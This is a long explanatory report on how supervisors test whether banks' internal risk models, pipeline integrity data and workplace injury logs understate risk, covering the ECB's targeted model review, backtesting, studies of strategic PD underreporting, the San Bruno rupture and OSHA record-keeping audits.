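The ECB could attach two kinds of binding measure to a finding. An obligation requires the bank to correct a fault by a deadline. A limitation restricts the use of the model, or changes its results, from the day the decision takes effect. The ECB used limitations mainly where a fault made the capital requirement too low, and kept them in force until it confirmed in writing that the bank had met the linked obligations. It could withdraw permission to use the model if the bank failed to comply.

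By May 2019 the ECB had issued about 80 decisions with roughly 20 obligations each, according to *The targeted review of internal models*, an interim account in its supervision newsletter. The final count was 253 decisions, some still in preparation when the 2021 report came out. Banks had less than a year to meet about a quarter of the obligations, 12 to 18 months for over 40%, and longer for the rest. Without other measures, these deadlines would have let banks benefit from a faulty model for a year or more.

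Limitations removed much of that benefit, and 74% of the decisions contained at least one. The ECB often multiplied the bank's own estimate. Most multipliers on the probability of default were between 1.1 and 1.2, though about a tenth exceeded 1.5. When nobody could measure the error in a model of loss given default, the ECB could set a minimum equal to the value in the simpler rules, which is 45% for typical unsecured loans. A bank that had estimated 30% would then need 50% more capital for those loans. It could keep its model, but had to fix it before benefiting from the lower estimate.

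The ECB therefore had to show only that the bank's number was unreliable, not what the right number was. The bank bore the consequences of the uncertainty until it produced better evidence.

Together, the limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved during the review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%, for the models it examined. At the 8% minimum, that amounts to €22 billion of capital. The median increase was 10% and the average 26%, so a few must have been very large.

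*ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models* (2021), an ECB press statement carried by the Malta Financial Services Authority, attributes the fall in banks' capital ratios to the discovery that "the banks held more risks than they previously estimated". The €275 billion is a poor measure of this additional risk, however, because it partly reflects precaution against uncertainty and new versions of models that banks had asked to introduce. It also leaves out the effects of corrections to models still to come and of improvements that some banks made before the investigators arrived.

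The project tested whether models complied with the law and treated similar risks alike, which differs from testing whether they predict losses well. The ECB calculated, for example, that its limitations considerably narrowed the differences between banks' average LGDs for large companies and financial institutions. But a common minimum narrows such differences even if it is far from the true losses. To learn whether the estimates improved, researchers would have to compare them with later defaults and recoveries.

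### What the findings imply about earlier approvals

National authorities approved many of these models before the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014. The ECB cautions that some findings arose because national supervisors had understood the rules differently or guidance had been unclear. For example, only a few countries had given banks explicit guidance on which years to use for the average default rate. A bank could therefore follow its supervisor's advice and still receive a finding years later. Other findings concerned standards that were still in draft. About 7% of findings on household and small-business models had no basis in a binding rule.

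Different national interpretations of the rules could plausibly explain an unusual discount rate, but they are a weak explanation for missing loss records or a year without backtesting. Some of these faults may have appeared only after approval, as staff left or lending changed. Others were probably there from the start, and the first reviewers either missed or accepted them. The ECB did not report how many of its findings had each cause, so the original reviewers' error rate remains unknown.

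An approval was nevertheless poor evidence that a model still met the rules. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but only if they repaired them, and most of its decisions also imposed limitations. Part of the problem is that, even before the review, European supervisors had too few people to handle banks' requests for new models and major changes. They managed the 200 investigations by moving staff from other inspections and hiring consultants, who were subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The repairs then gave supervisors more model changes to assess.

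### Trusting the models less

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, chose a different remedy. In its December 2017 reforms, it stopped allowing banks to model operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures) or LGD for some kinds of borrower that seldom default. The ECB therefore left operational risk out of its review. Its investigators found much the same weakness in LGD models that had led the Committee to act.

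The Committee also limited how much all of a bank's remaining models together can reduce its risk-weighted assets. Under the output floor, the bank's total cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If the standardised total is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If it then changes its models and they produce €50 billion, its requirement stays the same.

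The floor works even if no inspector understands the models, much like a rule that every pipe must be tested regardless of its risk score. But it misses some errors. If models mistakenly lower the total from €90 billion to €80 billion, the floor has no effect, because €80 billion is still above it. And because the floor applies to the whole bank, cautious estimates for some portfolios can hide an estimate that is too low for another.

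A bank at the floor also has less reason to improve its models, since a more accurate estimate may not change its capital requirement. It may prefer riskier loans if the standardised approach gives them the same weight as safe ones. A floor limits the damage from a bad model, but supervisors still have to examine models to identify the bad ones.

### Both approaches in 2025 and 2026

The European Union now uses both. Its version of the output floor took effect in January 2025 at 50%, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some transitional relief after that. At 55%, it affects only banks whose models produce a total more than 45% below the standardised one. By July 2025 the European Commission had postponed the new rules for trading risk to the start of 2026, and it intended to postpone them again to 2027, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council.

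Banks still need permission to use a model, and the ECB investigates and monitors models after approving them. The ECB (2025) explains in its revised guide that the law requires it to grant permission when a bank meets the requirements. It cannot refuse just because it distrusts models in general, so a lot depends on how precisely it interprets those requirements.

In July 2025 the ECB published its revised guide, which gives more detail on how banks should validate and audit their models and estimate PD and LGD. It also covers machine learning for the first time, after requests from the industry. Banks must be able to explain a machine learning model adequately and show that its performance justifies its complexity. The ECB says the guide will help banks that want to model fewer portfolios and use simpler methods for the rest.

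In March 2026, the ECB announced a shift towards assessing model changes after banks have made them. This could shorten the queue for approval, but it also makes the later checks more important, because a faulty change could lower a bank's capital requirement before an ECB specialist has examined it.

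## Can outcomes reveal that a model understates risk?

The ECB's specialists spent months on each bank but mainly tested whether its models followed the rules. Two other checks need no access to a model's inner workings. A supervisor can compare the model's past predictions with what happened (backtesting), or compare several operators' estimates of the same risk. Backtesting works fairly well for losses that occur a few times a year, but hardly at all for disasters expected once in thousands of years. Comparing operators can help when events are rarer, but it can only show that their estimates differ, not which is right.

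### Counting bad days

Each day, a bank that trades securities calculates a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. This limit, called the 99% value-at-risk, helps to set the bank's capital requirement, so a limit that is too low lets the bank hold less capital. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed a correct limit 2.5 times a year on average. The supervisor can check this using only the bank's daily limits and daily trading results.

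Chance alone will make the count differ from 2.5. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k exceedances in a year is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. A correct model has no exceedances in 8.1% of years, exactly two in 25.7%, and five or more in 10.8%. A model whose true exceedance rate is 2% instead of 1% has four or fewer in 43.9% of years. A supervisor who questions every bank with five or more exceedances will therefore suspect about one correct model in nine, and will pass nearly half of the models that fail twice as often as they should.

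Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show.

| Exceedances that trigger action | Correct models wrongly flagged | Models with double the rate missed | Models with triple the rate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
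| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Because no single threshold keeps both errors low, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceedances put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the model's capital figure is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.7 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2 in the red zone. So if two banks have the same modelled risk, one with ten exceedances needs a third more capital than one with four. In the amber zone, the supervisor should ask the bank for more information about the model before acting.

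Models that pass the test can still understate risk substantially. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) calculates the size of such an error for daily results that follow a normal distribution. Losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time and 1.88 standard deviations 3% of the time, so the correct 1% limit is nearly 25% higher than the 3% limit. A bank using the lower limit would still stay in the green zone in about one year in eight.

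Four years of data, or 1,000 trading days, would make a faulty model easier to detect. The Committee's method would then start the amber zone at 15 exceedances, and a model that produced exceedances at twice the proper rate would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But a bank's model and its trading may both change in four years, and a bank with a faulty model would hold too little capital in the meantime. The 1996 framework counts exceedances over the latest twelve months and repeats the count every quarter.

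The percentages also depend on the days being independent, so they are wrong if losses cluster in a crisis. Fees, which the model does not predict, can cancel out a trading loss that would have exceeded the limit. Trades made during the day can cause an exceedance even if the model is sound. Banks must therefore calculate each day's result twice, once as it actually was and once as if the previous evening's holdings had stayed the same, and use whichever gives the higher count of exceedances. Both counts treat a loss of ten times the limit the same as one just above it.

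### Why backtesting fails for rare disasters

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant estimates the yearly chance of a major release at 1 in 10,000, and no plant of this type has ever had one. A short calculation shows that this clean record is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Let p be the true chance of a release per plant per year, and n the number of plant-years without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely the record becomes, and by convention the supervisor rules out any p that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The highest p she cannot rule out is the solution of

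(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, rates up to about 3/n remain possible at 95% confidence after n trials without an event. Supporting an operator's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a release at each plant would therefore take about 30,000 plant-years without one, or 300 years for an industry with 100 identical plants. After ten years without a release, that industry would have 1,000 plant-years of data, which would still allow a yearly rate of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the operator's estimate.

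Under the rule, even a year of trading with no exceedances is slightly too short to support the bank's claim of a 1% rate, because it leaves rates up to 1.2% possible. Supporting that claim takes about 300 days without an exceedance. A pipeline model that predicts one rupture per 1,000 miles per year needs 3,000 mile-years without a rupture. An operator with 200 miles of pipe would need 15 years to accumulate them, and they would support only the model's average rate, not its ranking of individual segments.

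An accident is much stronger evidence about a risk model than a year without one. If the chemical plants' true rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 plant-years is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. One release would put the estimate in doubt, and two would all but refute it. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) gives a more extreme example from banking. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its models, should have occurred once in 10¹³⁵ years. Those losses were enough to reject the models without a longer record. For a chemical plant, however, evidence that strong would come from the kind of disaster the model was meant to help prevent.

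When disasters are too rare to provide enough data, operators can test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a leak becomes a major release only if both a gas detector and a shut-off valve fail, and each fails in 1 leak out of 100. About 300 trials of each part without a failure would support those two figures. If the failures are independent, both parts fail in 1 leak out of 10,000. But if a power cut or some other shared cause disables the valve in a tenth of the cases where the detector fails, both fail in 1 leak out of 1,000. No number of separate tests would reveal this. Pipeline models that add up threats have a similar weakness.

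### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

Loan defaults reveal understated risk less readily than trading losses do, but more readily than industrial disasters. A bank may have thousands of borrowers, but each estimate covers a year, and borrowers tend to default together in a recession. Ten years of data may therefore contain only one or two real tests of a model. Researchers with access to many banks' confidential records can test models better.

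*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. From 2007, German banks could apply to set their capital requirements with their own models. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that did so held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimated probability of default (PD) for some loans but not for those in portfolios still awaiting approval. The bank reported a PD for both groups.

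A manufacturer might borrow from two of these banks when only the first bank's model is approved. Both banks estimate the firm's PD, but only the first can hold less capital by giving a low figure. Behn and colleagues found that PDs for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where the capital requirement depended on them. At the median PD, that difference reduces the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

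In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues (2016) also compared the estimates with actual default rates. They reported that PDs used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, but found no such bias for loans under models still awaiting approval. If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for loans under the approved models would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

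The sample includes a recession, but the gap appeared in every year up to 2012, including the recovery. This matters because a PD is supposed to reflect a long-run average, so defaults above it in one bad year prove little. A recession also cannot explain why two banks disagree about the same firm. The approved portfolios are unlikely to have had the worst models, because banks had to start with models that performed well and had enough data behind them. That should have made the approved estimates better than the others.

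### Several banks, one loan

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each hold a share of the same loan. The banks' estimates of the loan's risk can be compared without waiting for the borrower to default.

In May 2011 the US Federal Reserve asked nine large banks for their estimates on such loans. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) analysed the 659 loans for which at least two banks replied. Half of the pairs of PDs differed by no more than 0.17 percentage points, which is still a wide gap given a median PD of 0.36%, and more than a tenth differed by over a full percentage point. But few banks were consistently high or low. Of the eight banks compared with the median bank, only three differed from it by more than chance could easily explain.

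For loss given default (LGD), by contrast, most banks were consistently above or below the median bank, one by 17.4 percentage points and another by 12.8 in the other direction. For an identical set of loans, the bank with the highest LGDs would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest.

In the survey, banks also contradicted each other about whether the borrower had pledged any collateral for 93 of the 659 loans (14%). Unless they understood the question differently, at least one bank's record was wrong for each of these loans, and the Federal Reserve could learn this without visiting any bank.

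Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used much more data, covering 14,870 shared loans and 15 banks over 14 quarters from 2010 to 2013. They compared each bank's PD for a loan with the median PD that banks reported for it. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above, and chance could not explain these differences. Firestone and Rezende had estimates from a single date and as few as 25 loans for one bank, so they could have missed all but the largest consistent differences between banks.

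Plosser and Santos then compared the gaps with each bank's capital ratio, its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. For each percentage point lower the capital ratio was, the bank's reported PDs were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with weak and strong capital ratios reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), also shows that banks with less capital report lower risk.

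However, the median may itself be wrong. Plosser and Santos did not test whether the PDs predicted defaults, so the weaker banks could have been right and the stronger ones too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet affect their capital. All nine banks in Firestone and Rezende's sample were in this trial period too, which may be another reason why so few of them had consistently low estimates.

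### Honest error or strategy?

Colliard derives predictions that can help researchers distinguish strategic model choice from honest error. If banks choose models strategically, stronger demand for loans or tighter capital rules should lead more of them to choose optimistic models. Neither change should affect the choice if the errors are honest.

The two studies of bias looked for similar patterns and found most of them. In Germany, banks reported lower PDs, even for the same firm, if they were short of capital or if loans made up more of their balance sheet. Interest rates on the loans with low PDs were at least as high as on the comparison loans, which suggests that the banks knew the risk and charged for it. In the United States, the link between weak capital and low PDs was stronger for large loans, which affect the capital requirement most, and for loans to private companies, about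 which outsiders know least.

Plosser and Santos also considered innocent explanations. Poor modelling by weak banks is an unlikely cause, because it should produce errors in both directions. A more relaxed attitude to risk at those banks is also unlikely, because the link remained when the researchers looked only at changes within each bank over time. The capital ratio could not be producing the pattern mechanically, because reporting low PDs raises a bank's ratio, which would create the opposite pattern.

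Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers, and explained that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that weak capital had the greatest effect on PDs for risky borrowers, and explained that a bank must cut a high PD further to save the same amount. Both findings may be correct, because the studies measured different things. But if the motive to save capital can explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence that banks act on that motive.

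The German data also give some idea of the banks' strategy. Banks do not seem to have rewritten old entries, since PDs did not fall significantly when an existing loan moved to an approved model. The problem was worse in new lending. In 2009, PDs understated actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud, and they note that many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Such a bank can reach a low total by repeatedly choosing whichever defensible method gives the lowest number, and an inspector could examine each choice and find nothing wrong.

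These tests can show that a group of banks responds to incentives, but they cannot prove that a particular bank understates risk, since its estimates may be low because it knows its borrowers better. Firestone and Rezende found that banks held smaller shares of the loans on which they expected higher losses. This suggests that the loss-given-default estimates, at least, reflected what the banks believed.

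A supervisor can remove a bank's incentive to understate risk without proving intent. In Colliard's analysis, a penalty on banks whose losses are improbable under their own models can make honest reporting worthwhile, and the higher multipliers in the Basel zones are such a penalty. But if the model is wrong only about extreme losses, the error comes to light when the bank is already bankrupt and cannot pay. The regulator must then demand enough capital that even a bank with extreme losses could pay a penalty, or reward banks for cautious estimates. The analysis also suggests that minimum capital requirements unrelated to risk can backfire, because they restrict lending by the safest banks, which pushes up interest rates and gives other banks more to gain from an optimistic model. This effect is theoretical, and its size in practice is unknown.

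### The 2026 benchmarking results

European supervisors must compare banks' risk estimates every year and investigate those that differ greatly from their peers'. If an estimate is too low and the bank's actual risk does not explain it, supervisors must take corrective action. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates the exercise, published the latest results in June 2026. Its report on credit risk (EBA, 2026) covers 99 banks and uses data from the end of 2024.

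On average, supervisors judged almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they judged 10 to 13% of estimates too low without justification, but they rarely judged more than 5% too high without justification. Honest errors should be more evenly split between high and low. However, supervisors have more reason to challenge low estimates, so part of the imbalance may come from their examining those estimates more closely.

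The comparison with outcomes was more reassuring than the German study. In every category of loan, average PDs were higher than average default rates over the previous ten years. This may be partly because banks had fixed their models after the ECB's review and under new EBA guidelines, and partly because those ten years exclude the financial crisis, which makes them an easy test. Default rates on most household lending have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs.

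Banks' PDs have become more alike. For companies, the range covering nearly all banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. LGDs show no clear trend. An important limitation is that each bank reports on its own customers. A bank with safer customers ought to have lower PDs, so the EBA sorted banks by their past default rates. PDs still varied widely among banks with similar rates, and the EBA has yet to establish why.

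Supervisors made limited use of the results. In 49% of their responses, they had not used the data to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem by other means. After an earlier comparison, however, 17 banks faced follow-up inspections and two of them were to receive higher capital requirements, according to *EU banks punished over lowball credit risk estimates*, an article on the news site Risk.net.

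A parallel exercise on trading models covered 43 banks. Banks can check their value-at-risk estimates against results 250 times a year. The EBA reports that differences in these estimates remained historically low, but that banks differed more in their estimates of losses under market stress and from defaults.

### Giving every operator the same case

Regulators can detect when a model understates risk by comparing its estimates with outcomes, if the events are frequent enough to count, or with other operators' estimates of the same risk. Most hazardous plants allow neither comparison, because serious accidents are rare and each operator assesses only its own equipment.

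A regulator can create the second condition by giving every operator the same hypothetical case. Plosser and Santos note that Britain's Financial Services Authority did this with banks in 2012 and found differences in their estimates of both probability of default and loss given default for a common set of loans. A pipeline regulator could send every operator descriptions of the same ten pipes and ask them to rank the pipes by risk. If the operators' models used different weights, some of the rankings would probably differ, and inspectors would know which operators to question first.

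Operators would know it was a test and might take more care than they do with their own pipes. They might also share a mistake, since companies that keep the default weights in the same vendor's software will produce the same ranking whether or not it is right. Plosser and Santos also warn that a bank subject to formal comparisons may report what it expects other banks to report instead of what it believes. Close agreement would then not be evidence that the estimates were sound.

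## How can a regulator tell whether incident and integrity records are true?

An operator that leaves accidents out of its records makes its risk model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a pipeline model predicts two leaks a year, and the operator has six but logs only two. A backtest against the log would show a perfect match, although the model predicts only a third of the actual leaks. Regulators therefore have to check the records too, usually with evidence from outside the operator's files.

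### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A record is missing | The operator has no pressure test result for a pipe | A list of the records that should exist |
| A record is wrong | The database lists a welded pipe as seamless | Digging up the pipe, or the original purchase order |
| An event never entered the log | A worker breaks a finger and nobody writes it down | Interviews, insurance claims, clinic records |
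| An event is in the log under a harmless category | The log shows no days off for a worker who spent a week at home | Payroll records |

Missing records are the easiest to find, because an inspector who knows which records to expect can see the gap. A wrong entry looks like a correct one. An unlogged event leaves no gap, because nobody knows in advance how many accidents the log should contain. A misclassified event is in the log, but an inspector who reads only the totals for serious accidents will miss it.

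### The wrong pipe at San Bruno

In September 2010, a gas pipe exploded in San Bruno, California, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), had wrongly listed the pipe in its database as seamless and made of X42, a standard grade of steel. Its survey sheets gave the same description, according to ENR's *NTSB San Bruno Explosion Report Centers on Pipeline Seam Welds*. An inspector who compared the database with the sheets would have found no discrepancy.

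PG&E relied on the database even after the explosion, when it told the NTSB that the failed pipe was seamless. The split seam was visible in the wreckage, as the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, pointed out in a report for its record-keeping case against the company (CPUC 2012).

The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) reports that PG&E installed six short pieces of pipe when it moved the line in 1956, and that five of them fell below the industry's welding and quality standards of the time. The rupture began in a lengthwise seam welded only part of the way through. The flaw would have been visible to the crew that installed the pipe.

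### How the error reached the risk model

A seamless pipe cannot have a defective seam. The NTSB explained in its 2015 study that PG&E failed to identify manufacturing defects as a threat to this segment because its data were poor. PG&E therefore scheduled no test that could find them. In 2009, the year before the explosion, it checked the segment by direct assessment, which looks only for corrosion.

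The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PG&E lists other faults in the company's integrity programme besides the database. The risk model gave too little weight to corrosion and manufacturing defects, and too much to excavation damage and ground movement. PG&E also left known problems out of its threat assessment, including seam cracks on the same line that dated from its construction in 1948. An inspector could have noticed both faults without digging up the pipe, by comparing the company's history of leaks and defects with its model.

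The wrong entry may well have been an honest mistake, but PG&E also used accurate records to avoid a test. Federal rules let an operator treat manufacturing defects as stable if the pressure had not risen above its highest level in the previous five years. In 2003 and 2008, PG&E raised the pressure to 400 pounds per square inch to set that five-year maximum. One of its directors acknowledged at an NTSB hearing that this let the company keep using only the corrosion check. A PHMSA official testified that the rule was not meant for avoiding tests.

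A pressure test would probably have exposed the bad weld regardless of what was in the database. California began requiring such tests for new pipes in populated areas in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970, but both exempted existing pipes. Operators could set the pressure limit for existing pipes at the highest operating pressure they had recorded between 1965 and 1970. The rule thus let operators use their own records instead of a physical test on an unknown share of the roughly 180,000 miles of American transmission pipe laid before 1970.

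### Why the inspections missed it

The California commission inspected PG&E's integrity programme in 2005, with PHMSA's help, and again in 2010. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA reports that these inspections missed almost all the problems the NTSB later found, many of which should have been easy to detect.

PHMSA's inspection protocol did not formally call for a check of the operator's pipe database. One item, on data accuracy, told inspectors to verify that the operator had checked its own data and had followed the industry standard where data were missing or suspect. State inspectors did look at some database entries at random, and they confirmed that PG&E used cautious values where the facts were unknown. This could catch an optimistic guess used to fill a blank, but "seamless X42" was a definite entry, so nothing indicated that a cautious value was needed. The rules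 also set no deadline for replacing missing or assumed data with real data.

In its defence, PG&E (2012) argued that the inspections before the explosion had not identified the data problems that the commission's staff later alleged, and that those problems had not contributed to the accident. The NTSB's account supports the first claim, but the inspections are poor evidence that the data were sound, because the inspectors never compared the database with the pipe. The NTSB's account contradicts the second claim, because it attributes the choice of the wrong test to poor data. The safety magazine ISHN reported the NTSB's chairman as saying that regulators had "placed a blind trust in the companies that they were charged with overseeing".

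In January 2011 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations calling on operators and regulators across the country to find and correct such errors, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. It urged PG&E to search for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records of its untested pipes in populated areas, base each line's pressure limit on its weakest part, and pressure-test any pipe whose records it could not find. In June the California commission ordered operators to test or replace such pipes. As with the European Central Bank's limits on unreliable bank models, the burden of the uncertainty fell on the operator.

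The NTSB wanted inspectors to verify that each operator has a procedure for keeping its data complete and accurate, but that would only check paperwork. It also suggested that inspectors compare an operator's leaks and failures with its risk model, which would be a stronger test.

### Gaps in the regulator's own data

Even a truthful operator can leave out information the regulator needs if the reporting form has no field for it. In its 2015 study, the NTSB wanted to know how often operators had dismissed a threat that later caused an accident. PHMSA's incident form recorded the cause but not whether the operator had previously identified it as a threat to the pipe. The form also did not require the results of earlier tests.

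Operators could also select only one main cause. If corrosion weakened a pipe beside a bad seam, the operator had to choose between corrosion and a material defect and explain the rest in the written description. The NTSB therefore could not determine how often threats combined to cause accidents. It recommended that PHMSA add fields for earlier test results, previously identified threats and multiple root causes.

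PHMSA's map of the country's pipelines, which inspectors use to prepare their visits, had a target accuracy of 500 feet. That is as large as the danger zone around a typical 24-inch pipe, so an inspector could not rely on the map to tell which houses were inside the zone. Operators estimated that they had mapped less than 22% of the mileage to within 50 feet. The map also did not show which pipes operators had classified as being in populated areas. Some state agencies kept their own maps because they found the national one inadequate.

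The NTSB tried to link the map to PHMSA's accident and annual report databases and found that some operator identification numbers did not match. Operators without a match between the map and the annual reports mostly had short pipelines, and pipeline sales may explain some of the differences between the map and the accident reports. But an inspector who searches by the wrong number can miss part of an operator's history.

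Reporting thresholds can also distort incident counts. The GAO noted in 2006 that whether an operator had to report an incident depended partly on the value of the escaped gas, with no adjustment for the price of gas. If the threshold were $50,000, a leak that lost $40,000 worth of gas would go unreported, but an identical leak would count after the price rose by 50%. The number of reported incidents would then rise even if the pipes leaked no more than before.

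### Injuries that never reach the log

Workplace injuries are much more common than pipeline ruptures, and clinics or insurers often have records of them, so researchers can estimate how many are missing from employers' logs. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many employers to log work injuries that need more than first aid.

The GAO reviewed OSHA's checks on these logs in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009). Each year OSHA audited the records of about 250 worksites, a representative sample of some 130,000 in high-hazard industries. It left out eight high-hazard industries because it had not updated its list of industries since 2002. A representative sample works well for estimating the overall error rate, but each site had only about a 1 in 520 chance of being audited in a given year.

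OSHA did not always require its inspectors to interview workers, although workers were the only source of information that did not come from the employer. Inspectors who did interview workers did so about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left and others had forgotten the details.

The GAO also surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers, and more than a third said they had been pressured to undertreat an injury so that the employer would not have to log it. If a nurse bandages a cut that needs stitches, the treatment notes describe first aid, and the employer has grounds to leave the cut out of the log. An auditor who compares the log with the notes will find no discrepancy, so only the worker, or a doctor who sees the wound later, can reveal that the cut needed stitches.

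*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched Michigan data from the national injury survey, which relies on employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims and other records for 1999 to 2001. The survey missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% when estimated cases missing from all the sources are included. Part of the gap exists because the survey and the compensation system define and count cases differently, not because employers misreported them.

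OSHA has since made matching easier. A 2023 rule required worksites with at least 100 employees in certain high-hazard industries to submit the individual entries in their logs, starting in 2024. Previously they had submitted only totals. With individual entries, an inspector can check whether a particular injury in an insurance claim, such as a broken finger, was logged, which is impossible with only a total.

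### Checking records against other evidence

Checking a log against an outside list is called reconciliation. It works best if the people who keep the outside list have their own reason to be accurate, as an insurer does when it pays a claim. If the operator supplies both lists, the same mistake may appear in each, as it did in PG&E's database and survey sheets.

Interviews can uncover events that nobody recorded, especially if the inspector chooses whom to interview and speaks to them soon after the event, without a manager present. They are less useful for checking old integrity data, since nobody at PG&E in 2010, for example, was likely to remember a weld from 1956.

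An inspector can check integrity data by digging up a random sample of pipes and comparing them with the records. By the rule of three, 300 digs without a wrong entry would support an error rate below 1%. But random digs are unlikely to find a single dangerous pipe. The San Bruno segment was 1,742 feet long, and the NTSB's urgent recommendations covered more than 1,800 miles of PG&E's pipe. If an inspector had dug at 300 random points along those 1,800 miles, the chance of hitting the segment would have been about 1 in 20.

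Inspectors can improve their odds of finding errors by also checking entries where a mistake would matter most, such as old, untested pipes whose "seamless" label exempts the operator from a test. This targeted sample will probably have a higher error rate than the whole database, so inspectors need a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate.

### Estimating the events that both lists miss

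Reconciliation finds events that are on only one of the two lists. Two-list estimation (capture-recapture) uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many events are on neither.

Suppose an operator's log contains 120 events, an outside list contains 80, and 40 events are on both. The log includes 40 of the 80 events on the outside list, or half. If it also includes half of all events, its 120 entries imply a total of about 240. In general,

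total = events in log × events on outside list / events on both = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different events, so about 80 of the estimated 240 are on neither. With lists this size, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 200 to 280 because of chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. In practice, a serious injury is more likely than a minor one to appear on both. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low. The table shows how 450 events could produce the same lists.

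| | Serious events | Minor events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| In the operator's log | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| On the outside list | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| On both | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| **Two-list estimate** | **50** | **400** | **240** |

Estimating serious and minor events separately gives the right total of 450, while a single estimate misses almost half. A regulator should therefore divide the events by severity, and perhaps by site or type of work, before using the formula. But if the operator keeps some events off both lists, for instance by persuading workers not to file insurance claims, the formula cannot count them, however the regulator divides the rest.

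The estimate is too high if being on one list makes an event less likely to be on the other. This could happen if supervisors don't log events that workers have already reported to the insurer. Poor matching also makes the estimate too high. If misspelt names hide 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises from 240 to 320.

If serious events dominate both lists, the estimate is best read as a minimum. If the log contains 120 events and the estimate is 240, the regulator would still have good reason to investigate, as long as events are matched correctly between the lists and both lists cover the same kinds of event.

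### Punishing bad records and encouraging reports

Once a regulator can find missing events, it has to decide what to do about them. Logging an accident may cost an operator something, such as higher insurance premiums or a lost contract. Hiding it costs nothing unless the regulator finds out. For an operator that cares only about money, logging is the cheaper choice when

cost of logging < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

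If logging an injury costs a company $10,000 and the only chance of discovery is an audit that reaches 1 site in 520, the penalty for not logging it must exceed $5.2 million to deter the company. Actual penalties are far smaller. In December 2022, OSHA cited Amazon for 14 record-keeping violations at six warehouses, including unlogged and misclassified injuries, and proposed penalties totaling $29,008, or about $2,100 per violation. OSHA also checks logs during ordinary inspections, so the real chance of discovery is higher, but it would have to be far higher for penalties this small to deter companies.

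Checking records against outside lists can raise the chance of discovering hidden injuries. If matching with insurance claims revealed half of them, a penalty above $20,000 would be enough to deter hiding in this example. Fining operators for the accidents themselves discourages honest reporting, because it makes logging an accident more expensive.

Penalties on the operator also do little about workers who don't report their injuries. Workers may fear for their jobs, as the GAO found, or fear losing a bonus tied to a low injury rate. The operator can then record every injury it knows of and still have an incomplete log. A manager who faces a fine for a bad record may put more pressure on workers to keep quiet.

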